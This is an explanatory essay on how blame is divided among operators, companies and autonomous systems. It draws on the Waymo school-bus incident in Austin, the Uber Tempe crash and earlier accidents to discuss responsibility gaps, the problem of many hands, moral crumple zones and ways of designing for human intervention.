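# Dividing blame between people and machines in networked autonomous systems, and designing for human intervention

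## What does it mean to blame someone when people and machines act through a network?

A networked autonomous system is a group of machines that act without step-by-step human direction and exchange data with each other, a company and human staff. Examples include fleets of robotaxis (taxis with no driver on board) and teams of AI agents (software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks). When such a system does harm or breaks a rule, several parties have usually contributed: the people who built it, the company that runs it, remote staff, bystanders and the machines themselves. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have tried to work out how to divide blame among them. Engineers have worked on how to let a person step in before things go wrong. These problems are connected because most accounts of blame excuse people for what they had no real chance to prevent.

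### A school bus in Austin

A minor incident in Texas contains most of the difficulties. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was coming the other way on the undivided road. It was the first vehicle to stop. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, gave the sequence in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

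1. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car's software sent a prompt to the company's remote assistance desk: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth car passed, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo car.
4. A remote operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same.

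Nobody crashed. Texas law nonetheless requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and to stay stopped.

These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the case as ongoing in April 2026. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, and none had appeared by early December. Two days after the preliminary account came out, a trade magazine ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the NTSB had recorded only that a person gave a wrong answer and had not determined that the error caused the illegal passing.

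There are at least four candidates for blame. The car's software sent the operator the question and then drove on. The operator answered it wrongly. Waymo designed the software, chose the wording of the prompt, and staffed and trained the desk. The drivers of five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. The prompt combined two questions, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was one with its signals off. The published account does not make clear which the operator meant.

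### Four senses of "responsible"

Much of the confusion in cases like this arises because people use "responsible" to mean several different things. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) distinguish four of these meanings, adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

*Causal responsibility* means having been a cause of the event, though not necessarily the only or the main one. They suggest testing whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. In Austin, one such set might contain the stopped bus, software that treats "No" as grounds to proceed, and the operator's "No". If the car would have stayed stopped without that answer, the operator was a cause. So was Waymo, which supplied the software and the prompt. If the car would have proceeded anyway, the answer does not help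 explain the outcome. Nobody has published what the software would have done after a "Yes" or after silence, so whether the operator was a cause remains open. The other drivers caused their own violations but, as far as anyone has reported, did not cause Waymo's.

*Role responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The operator's task was to answer the prompt correctly. Waymo had a broader duty to run its cars safely and to give its staff a job they could do. Porter and colleagues propose that a fair role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The last criterion matters here because Waymo measures its operators on both correctness and handling time, according to its February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. These measures can conflict when a picture is hard to read, although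 nothing published shows that this operator was hurrying. Software can also have tasks, such as staying stopped for a school bus, but on this account it cannot have duties.

*Legal liability* means that someone can be punished or ordered to pay. A negligence claim needs a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused, so with no crash there was nothing to compensate. Porter and colleagues treat actual harm as the trigger for liability in general, which seems too narrow for traffic law, because failing to stop is a violation under the Texas statute whether or not it causes harm. Waymo knew of 12 citations for similar passings in Austin and elsewhere during autumn 2025. No current legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person, so the software cannot be liable, but a company is a legal person and can be.

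*Moral responsibility* has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, an event is attributable to someone, meaning that it came from their voluntary choice and others can reasonably ask for their reasons. In the stronger form, which is what blame ordinarily means, they are accountable for the event and deserve resentment, demands for an apology, or punishment.

The statement "the operator was responsible" can therefore be true in one sense and false in another. The operator had the task of answering and answered wrongly, but whether the operator deserves blame depends on further conditions.

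### When moral blame is fair

Philosophers disagree about much of this, but most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists them as a causal connection with some control over the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. Porter and colleagues treat freedom as part of control, and they count the knowledge condition as met if the person could reasonably have foreseen the result. For accountability, they also require that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others are entitled to expect.

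The human drivers are the easy case. Each controlled a vehicle and, in clear daylight, could have seen the lights and the stop arms. Unless they had some excuse that nobody has reported, they meet every condition.

The operator's blame is harder to judge. The operator had control over the answer but did not drive the car. What the operator knew depends largely on what the screen showed. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that the company's operators can watch live feeds from the car's exterior cameras, look at a 3D reconstruction of the scene, and rewind the feeds. The operator therefore probably had the means to see the signals. The NTSB has not published what the feeds showed at that moment, how long the operator looked, or whether the interface let the operator reply "unsure".

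Poor information excuses a mistake only when no available action was safe given what the person knew. *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021), a computer science paper, illustrates this with a toy example in which a red car and a blue car approach an intersection. They crash if both go forward, and either can prevent the crash by stopping. If they crash, both are responsible in a thin sense, because each had the power to avoid it. Blame also requires knowledge, and red may be unable to tell what blue is doing. But red is still blameworthy, because stopping would have avoided the crash whatever blue was doing.

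In Austin, an operator who could not make out the lights seems to have had a safe answer too. Answering "yes" would presumably have kept the car waiting, with some delay. That is a reason to put some blame on the operator, though a weaker one if the desk's rules or screens made caution difficult.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues think it reasonable that any agent with a degree of autonomy, including a machine, takes a degree of responsibility. Porter and colleagues deny that an AI system can be morally responsible, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. The two positions are closer than they appear, because Yazdanpanah and colleagues are mainly testing whether a component had an action available that would have avoided the outcome. A robotaxi can pass that test. The result is useful for finding the fault, but it gives no one a reason to resent the car or to stop asking about the people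 who built it.

### Approving, supervising and being on call

How much control a person has depends on the way the system involves them. There are three common arrangements:

- **Approving each act.** The machine does nothing until a person agrees, as when an AI agent needs its user's consent before every payment. Engineers call this having a human "in the loop".
- **Supervising with power to interrupt.** The machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as a safety driver does in a test car. The usual phrase is "on the loop".
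- **Being available on call.** Nobody watches continuously. A person helps when the machine, or someone using it, makes a request.

What a person can be blamed for depends on their role. Someone who approves an act shares the blame for it. A supervisor can also be at fault for an omission, such as failing to notice a hazard. A person on call can fairly be blamed for responding badly or not at all, but not for a hazard they were never told about. Moving staff from supervision to on-call work therefore makes the company responsible for noticing hazards through its software.

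Waymo uses the third arrangement. Its operators do not monitor particular cars. They wait in a general pool, take a request from whichever car sends one, and usually finish within seconds. The Austin exchange looked a lot like approval, because the car stood still, a person answered, and the car went. But it may not have been, since Waymo also wrote that its software keeps making its own decisions while it waits and settles most questions before an answer arrives. Zoox, another robotaxi company, mixes the categories differently. Its staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car requests it.

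A separate distinction is between *remote assistance*, in which a remote operator gives information or advice while the machine keeps driving, and *remote driving*, in which the operator directly controls the vehicle's movement. Waymo, whose *Advice, not control* (2026) has this distinction in its title, maintains that it has no remote drivers. Tesla told Senator Markey that its operators may take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour.

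The line is less clear in practice than in the definitions. A Waymo operator can report that a lane is closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a whole path for the car's software to evaluate. Waymo also has a tool with which specially trained staff could prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, though as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. The more specific a person's input, the more of the car's behaviour can be attributed to them.

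Companies answer that the car can always reject a remote operator's input. Nuro, which also runs driverless vehicles, wrote that its system is designed to override any input from an assistant that could create a safety risk, and others gave similar assurances. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances. The criticism is partly fair. One incident at Waymo doesn't test Nuro's or Zoox's software, and Waymo promised only that its system *can* reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. But the Austin operator was answering the car's question about a fact, not suggesting a path. A car can check a proposed path against its own sensors. When it requests a fact because its own perception is unclear, it has much less to check the answer against, so the ability to reject input probably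 offers the least protection in the cases where the operator matters most.

### What the network adds

When a human driver misjudges a school bus, the mistake affects one car, but a software fault may affect every car in a fleet. Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes such a fault from a few months before the Austin incident. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Together, the feature and the new predictions caused some cars that had stopped for a school bus to determine that they were in its way and drive on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all with the defect. Because the cars shared software, Waymo could also repair them quickly, updating every car between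 5 and 17 November.

The January incident and others came after that repair. The Austin radio station Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported another passing incident on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the repair had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete.

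Errors can also spread through a network, and people may trust them more as they spread. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after misidentifying it as a military aircraft, killing all 290 passengers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two nearby warships had identified the airliner correctly, but their captains did not dispute the call because they assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its advanced Aegis defence system, had better information. The Austin exchange relied on similar trust between a machine and a person. The car would have received the same "No" whether the person had guessed or judged carefully.

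Distance makes this worse, because people who act from far away may see only part of what they bring about and may feel less responsible for it. An operator who returns to the pool within seconds may never learn what the car did next. The Novi office that answered the Austin prompt also dealt with a collision in Santa Monica, California, eleven days later. The NTSB found that an operator in that office called 911 and then directed the car to the kerb.

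When many people and decisions contribute to an outcome, it is also hard to say who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of "many hands". The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s because of software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports. Any one of these failures might not have been fatal without the others. In extreme cases, many hands may leave a responsibility gap, where people want to blame someone but no party meets the conditions for blame. In a robotaxi fleet, many people also act at the same time. One fleet had about 70 operators on duty for some 3,000 cars in early 2026, with each operator dealing with one small part of the work at a time.

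No operator in that position could be expected to spot a pattern across school buses, but the company could. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest judging blame by vehicles' pooled knowledge when they belong to the same firm and can therefore share what they know. On that approach, Waymo cannot excuse itself on the grounds that no single car or operator had all the information. It logs and audits every exchange between operators and cars, and it had filed a recall for the same manoeuvre a month before the Austin incident.

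## Can a harm be nobody's fault?

The Austin incident has several candidates for blame and no agreed way to rank them. Some philosophers think autonomous machines also create responsibility gaps, in which nobody is to blame for a harm. Others think such gaps do not exist, or that they exist but do little damage.

### The argument from learning machines

The argument dates from 2004, when Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, asked who answers for a machine that changes its own rules as it runs. It goes roughly like this:

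1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The manual specifies what the machine will do. An operator who runs it as specified accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer answers for any departure from the specification.
3. A learning machine alters its behaviour during use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or direct what it will do in a particular case.
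4. For some of what it does, then, nobody had enough control to deserve blame.

Matthias starts with a case that involves no learning. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society absorbs the loss. In a second case, the vehicle steers itself, using what it has learned about which ground is hard to cross from video it recorded after landing. When this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician has given no command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written.

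He reasons the same way about an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so a mistake doesn't necessarily mean that anyone built it badly.

The weak point is the step from "nobody could predict this" to "nobody is to blame". The elevator's manufacturer could have known that the system would sometimes strand people, even if it could not have known that this executive would miss this meeting, and it could perhaps have set a maximum wait. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be at fault for selling such elevators without proper warnings, though he doubts that a safe alternative would always exist.

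Another of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer. Its designers made it err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. Matthias thinks the programmer did the best that anyone could and so escapes blame for the false alarms. That may be right, but somebody chose to accept more false alarms and can be asked to defend that choice. He also rejects having a specialist check every diagnosis, since the program is meant for places without specialists. Companies that automate to reduce staff face the same difficulty when they promise human checks.

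Robotaxis fit the argument less well than the elevator does. The fault behind Waymo's 2025 recall came from software that the company released to its fleet and later replaced, so Waymo had far more control than the manufacturer Matthias describes. AI agents are closer to his examples because they act on instructions, documents and messages that their developers never saw, even though many of them do not retrain themselves in use.

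### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to an autonomous weapon that does something we would call a war crime if a soldier did it. He considers blaming the designers, the machine or the officer who ordered its use. The designers built the weapon to make its own decisions, so its particular choices are not theirs. The machine cannot be blamed because nobody can punish it. Sparrow objects to blaming the officer because officers would then sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

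Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, but Sparrow concludes that armies should not deploy autonomous weapons, because he holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. That premise is harder to apply to road deaths. If a driver has an unforeseeable heart attack and kills a pedestrian, nobody is at fault, yet few people would conclude that driving is unethical.

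Even for weapons, three candidates for blame may be too few. Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that armies already spread responsibility through a chain of command. On that view, the officer who activates a weapon need not bear all the responsibility, because superiors also decide which weapons to field and under what constraints. This works best where ranks and duties are clear, and a group of companies whose software happens to interact has no chain of command.

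### Many hands

The problem of many hands is older and can arise without autonomous machines. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in 1980 when writing about public officials, whose individual contributions can look too small or too innocent to blame. Besides the Therac-25 overdoses, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, to which design errors, human errors, organisational culture and a lack of training all contributed.

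*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, uses the *Herald of Free Enterprise* to distinguish this problem from the responsibility gap. The ferry capsized outside Zeebrugge, Belgium, on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had not fitted lights that would have warned the captain. Several people were at fault, and it is hard to know how much blame each deserves. In a true responsibility gap, even a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame.

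The distinction is useful, but in some cases of many hands, too, nobody seems to be at fault. Suppose three managers must decide whether to launch a robotaxi service. Company rules require them to vote separately on whether the brakes, the sensors and the remote assistance desk are ready, and the service launches if each item gets a majority.

| | Brakes ready? | Sensors ready? | Desk ready? | Favours launch? |
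|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Launch goes ahead |

Every manager thinks the launch is a mistake, but the rules produce it anyway. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. If the cars then hurt someone, each manager can truthfully say they opposed the launch. We might still blame them for not objecting when they saw the result, or blame whoever wrote the rules.

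Better rules would not remove the problem entirely. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), a paper on formal models of group decisions, describes Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees's result that, in settings like this one, any procedure that avoids both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility (roughly, different people answering for different parts of the outcome) must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the decision.

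### How a network combines the two problems

A chain of AI agents can be unpredictable, like Matthias's elevator, and also involve many contributors, as the ferry case did. Everyone knows who built the elevator and who runs it, and the ferry's open door was easy to understand. With AI agents, both difficulties can occur together. For example, one company's purchasing agent might engage a second company's negotiating agent, which calls a third company's payment tool. Each may behave in ways its developer did not foresee, and no one person chose the combination.

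Srinivasan (2026), writing about liability for such systems, notes that a company may not know which other agents its agent has called on. Without a record of the instructions and data passed at each handoff, a court cannot tell which agent caused the harm. As with the ferry, the problem is mostly ignorance, and better records would reduce it. But records would not help if every party had acted reasonably on what it could know.

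*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes a failure that could occur even with complete records. When agents produce decisions faster than people can verify them, staff may follow every procedure and the software may work as designed, yet nobody will have understood what they approved. Suppose agents submit 500 software changes a day to a reviewer who can properly examine only 50, and the reviewer signs all 500. It would be unfair to blame the reviewer for missing a fault in one of the other 450, at least if refusing to sign was not a real option. But whoever set the workload could have seen from the same figures that it was too large, so this looks more like a management failure than a harm that is nobody's fault.

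Companies may respond by having machines watch other machines. *Responsibility, Habit, and Control* (2026) describes this as an emerging way to manage systems too fast and complex for people to monitor. A supervising system may catch more errors, but when it fails too, there is one more contributor to consider and perhaps one more developer.

This may not be a new kind of moral problem. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the AI responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a collective can be responsible. If so, we should look for ways to divide blame among the contributors or assign it to a group.

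### Blaming every contributor

In 2016, the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a way to assign responsibility when harmless local actions in a network add up to a harmful result. Every node that causally contributed is fully responsible by default, whatever it intended, though the default can be overridden. *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* explains that we can divide responsibility for a group's act when it is a sum of individual moral acts, but that this is much harder when some contributors are programs, or people working together through a platform. Floridi borrows partly from strict liability, the legal practice of making someone pay without proof of fault, and from how engineers train a neural network by passing its error back through all its layers.

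This gives everyone a reason to improve the network, including people who would otherwise say their part was harmless. *Algorithmic Authority and Moral Responsibility* (Karpova, 2025) likewise treats responsibility as distributed among designers, users, institutions and algorithms.

But the proposal gives up much of what people ordinarily mean by blame. In Austin, the school bus driver's lawful stop was a necessary part of what happened, so under Floridi's default the driver would start out responsible and need an exemption, which seems backwards. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a practical worry, that responsibility for autonomous agents could become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". Floridi gives every node full responsibility rather than a small share, but someone who is told that forty parties are fully responsible may still not know whom to approach. His scheme is more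 convincing for deciding who should help repair a network than for deciding who deserves resentment.

### Blaming the company

A company can be a more definite target for blame. It has procedures for setting goals, gathering information and acting on reasons, and its decisions can differ from what any member wants, as the launch vote showed. Defenders of group agency infer that the company itself can have something like beliefs and intentions, because its internal states play the same role that beliefs and intentions play in a person. On this view, a company can deserve blame for a decision even when no employee does.

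Critics reply that a company is only its members, and that talk of what it "decided" is shorthand. They can add that a fine falls on shareholders, staff and customers who may have done nothing wrong. It is also unclear whether blame can hurt a company in the way it can hurt a person. These objections have some force against the idea that companies deserve to suffer, but less against demanding that a company explain itself, apologise and change, since it can do all of these and individual employees often cannot do them on its behalf.

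The larger limitation is that a network is not always a group agent. Waymo's cars, software and remote desk belong to one company with one management, and its operators share an employer or at least a client. The three companies in the purchasing example have no common board, budget or decision procedure. We can blame each company for its own conduct, but there is no larger organisation to blame for how their agents interacted.

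### Blaming the machine

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues against filling the responsibility gap by blaming the machine that acted, at least for now, because there is no point in blaming something that blame cannot affect. On this account, the capacity to feel is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. A dog that knocks over a vase with its tail can feel pain, but we do not hold it responsible. The chapter leaves open whether future machines could be responsible. If a scientist gradually replaced a person's neurons with chips that did the same work, it would be rash to insist that the resulting being could not feel pain.

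In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) adds that autonomous systems have no intentions and cannot respond to moral reasons, and compares blaming them to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather. That description fits a drone of 2022 better than it fits current AI agents, which can discuss moral considerations and often act differently when someone raises them. It is much harder to say whether this amounts to appreciating a moral reason. Some philosophers compare such systems to an idealised psychopath, who can learn what other people count as wrong without feeling that it matters.

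*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* makes a more practical case for dealing with the machine directly when an AI causes harm and has no identifiable owner. People might need rules for acting against the AI itself, for example by freezing its funds or cutting off its access. They could do this without believing it deserved to suffer, much as a city can impound an abandoned car.

### Answering for what one delegates

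Another approach is to accept that the machine did the harmful thing and examine the responsibility of the person who gave it the job. Porter (2021), in a doctoral thesis on harms that nobody foresaw, grants that such harms give the gap argument some credence and replies with an argument based on delegation. The idea is familiar from human organisations, where a manager who hands over a task no longer controls each step but remains answerable for choosing a suitable delegate, setting limits and arranging checks.

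*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives two examples that support this. An officer who arms a child soldier cannot control what the child then does, yet we blame the officer if the child kills civilians. A driver who injures a cyclist during an epileptic seizure has no control at that moment, but if they knew they had epilepsy, they knowingly took the risk when they got into the car. The chapter concludes that people who lose control are still responsible for dangers they foresaw, or should have foreseen, when they set events in motion. This is a strong reply to Matthias because it keeps his requirement of control and only moves it to an earlier time.

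The chapter seems too harsh on users when it applies this idea. It treats the occupant of a self-driving car as the most obvious candidate for blame if the car hits a cyclist, since occupants know that such accidents happen. That may be fair to someone who owns the car and chooses how to use it, but a robotaxi passenger chooses a destination and has no say over software, maintenance or staffing. If blame rests on delegation, most of it should go to the company that put the car into service.

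The chapter also acknowledges that a gap remains where the consequences are unforeseeable. Blame therefore depends largely on what people should have known, and philosophers disagree about when ignorance is culpable. As Goetze explains, Michael Zimmerman holds that ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. George Sher allows blame for ignorance that stems from the person's own traits, such as habitual carelessness, even if they never realised they were doing wrong. For example, a manager who never asked which outside agents the company's purchasing agent could engage may well be blameworthy on Sher's view, but on Zimmerman's that depends on whether the manager knew at some point that they ought to ask.

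Delegation is harder to apply to long chains, because the original instruction may authorise less and less of what happens. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "consent gap" in teams of robots, where no identifiable direct or passed-on consent covers a robot's specific physical action. For example, a patient might agree to one robot's help with moving around the house, and a second robot might then lift them in a way nobody had asked them about. The person who first delegated is clearly answerable for starting the chain, but it is less clear that they are to blame for the final action.

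Goetze answers by separating blame from the duty to respond. He accepts that nobody may be blameworthy for some of these harms, but argues that computing professionals must still take responsibility for them because their own agency is closely connected to the systems they make. He calls this "moral entanglement". It would require developers to do more than express regret, and it prevents them from taking praise for a system's successes while disowning its harms. It does not give victims someone to resent, which will disappoint those who think the harm calls for resentment.

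### Would a gap matter?

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts the debate into "fatalists", who think the gap cannot be closed, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope. Among the deflationists, Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and that people can be responsible for harm because they are in command. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no special gap, because our practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to include new kinds of machine. These replies are persuasive in ordinary cases, where someone has clear authority over a system, but less so in the purchasing example, where each company commands only its own part.

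Peter Königs asked in 2022 why a responsibility gap would be bad if one existed. One answer is that we need blame to prevent harms from recurring, but *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that a programmer can often repair an AI system without anyone being punished, as Waymo tried to do with its software update. Another answer is that blame affirms the victim's worth, to which the chapter replies that other practices, such as funerals, do this too. Danaher has argued that gaps are sometimes desirable because they relieve people of the burden of tragic choices.

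The point about prevention is weaker than it looks, because technical repair prevents a second accident only if someone has enough reason to pay for it, and a company that expects nobody to be at fault has less reason. A funeral does not change that, and people who want a culprit may still blame whoever was closest to the machine, which is how a moral crumple zone forms.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating the gap as one thing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide it into four. Matthias and Sparrow had in mind the *culpability gap*, where nobody deserves blame. In Austin, this gap is probably small or absent, given how much Waymo already knew about its cars and school buses.

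A *moral accountability gap* arises when the people involved cannot understand or explain what happened, even to themselves. An operator who types "No" and never learns how the answer affected the car may face this gap. A *public accountability gap* arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from those with power over them. The public still lacks a full explanation of the Austin incident, whether or not anyone was to blame.

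An *active responsibility gap* arises when the people who design and run a system do not know what they ought to prevent in future, or lack the means or motivation to prevent it. Repairing software after each accident does not close this gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour designing for meaningful human control. That control would have to cover the people who write the prompts and set the staffing levels, as well as the operator who answers the prompts.

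## When is it unfair to blame the nearest person?

After an accident, it is usually easier to identify the person who was sitting beside the machine or answering its questions than the people who designed it and decided how many staff to hire. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that blame therefore tends to fall on the nearest operator, even one who had little control over what the machine did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but in a moral crumple zone a person absorbs the blame and the technology appears sound.

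### How blame moved at Three Mile Island

One of Elish's main examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, two maintenance workers who were trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from a reactor. The reactor shut itself down, as its designers had intended, and backup pumps started. Then several failures combined:

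- A relief valve opened to release pressure and jammed, so cooling water drained away.
- Someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, which blocked the backup water supply. Nothing in the control room indicated this.
- The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full.
- Believing that there was too much water, they switched off the remaining backup pumps.

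The core went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of it melted. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A later Associated Press story reported that the operators had made the accident far worse because they did not understand what the reactor was doing. Only its closing lines mentioned that control rooms are often badly designed. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

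Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that "human error" generally refers to operators and not to designers or managers. The magazine School Bus Fleet used the phrase this way in its headline about Austin.

Formal rules, like headlines, can shift blame onto the nearest person. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Elish explains that certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, only the pilots could have failed, because the autopilot had worked correctly. Airbus already knew that the sensors on this aircraft model could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this plane.

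Operators do not always take the blame. The press blamed the computer for the Therac-25 radiation overdoses. Elish suggests this was because the public learned of the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when inquiries had already faulted the manufacturer, and because the technicians could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first person killed by a self-driving test car. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was in the driver's seat as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data:

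| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | The software judged her to be outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | It predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternately | It predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | It still judged her to be outside the car's path |
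| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | It planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | It recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | Vasquez took the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road.

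Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. Uber's setup also disabled Volvo's emergency braking system whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the braking system's sensors worked perfectly. The system avoided her in 17 simulations and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

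Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She had been looking down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. A television show was streaming on her video service account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's control screen, but the car's data showed that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said instead that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at Uber's staff messaging program on a work phone (Newsday, 2023).

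The NTSB found that she would have had a clear view of Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

The NTSB also strongly criticised Uber. The company's self-driving unit had no safety division, no manager working solely on safety and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it cut the staff in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). Uber recorded its drivers on video but seldom checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. It therefore knew that some drivers used their phones, and it had removed the colleague most likely to notice. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and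 lack of measures against inattention as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, but not Uber. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without giving reasons, and returned the decision on charging Vasquez to the first office. Her letter came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report on the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, *Arizona State Law Journal*). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez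 had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that a crash was bound to happen once Uber had put her in the car alone.

### Does the label fit a driver who was not watching?

The term "moral crumple zone" fits Vasquez only partly, because it describes a person with limited control, and she had a brake, a steering wheel, a clear view and three weeks of training. In the last seconds before the crash, she could have done more to save Herzberg than anyone else. If she was watching the show, she was also at fault for choosing to do so before the emergency began, not just for a lapse during it.

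The label fits the legal outcome better than it fits Vasquez. She was the only person prosecutors charged, although Uber had made her the main safeguard for unfinished software and then made her job harder. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Employers should plan for typical failings, which is a good reason to blame Uber more, but not necessarily to blame Vasquez much less, since two parties can each be seriously at fault for the same death.

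If Vasquez was reading work messages, her employer's own program was part of the distraction, and she has a better excuse. She pleaded guilty, so no trial settled the dispute about the phones.

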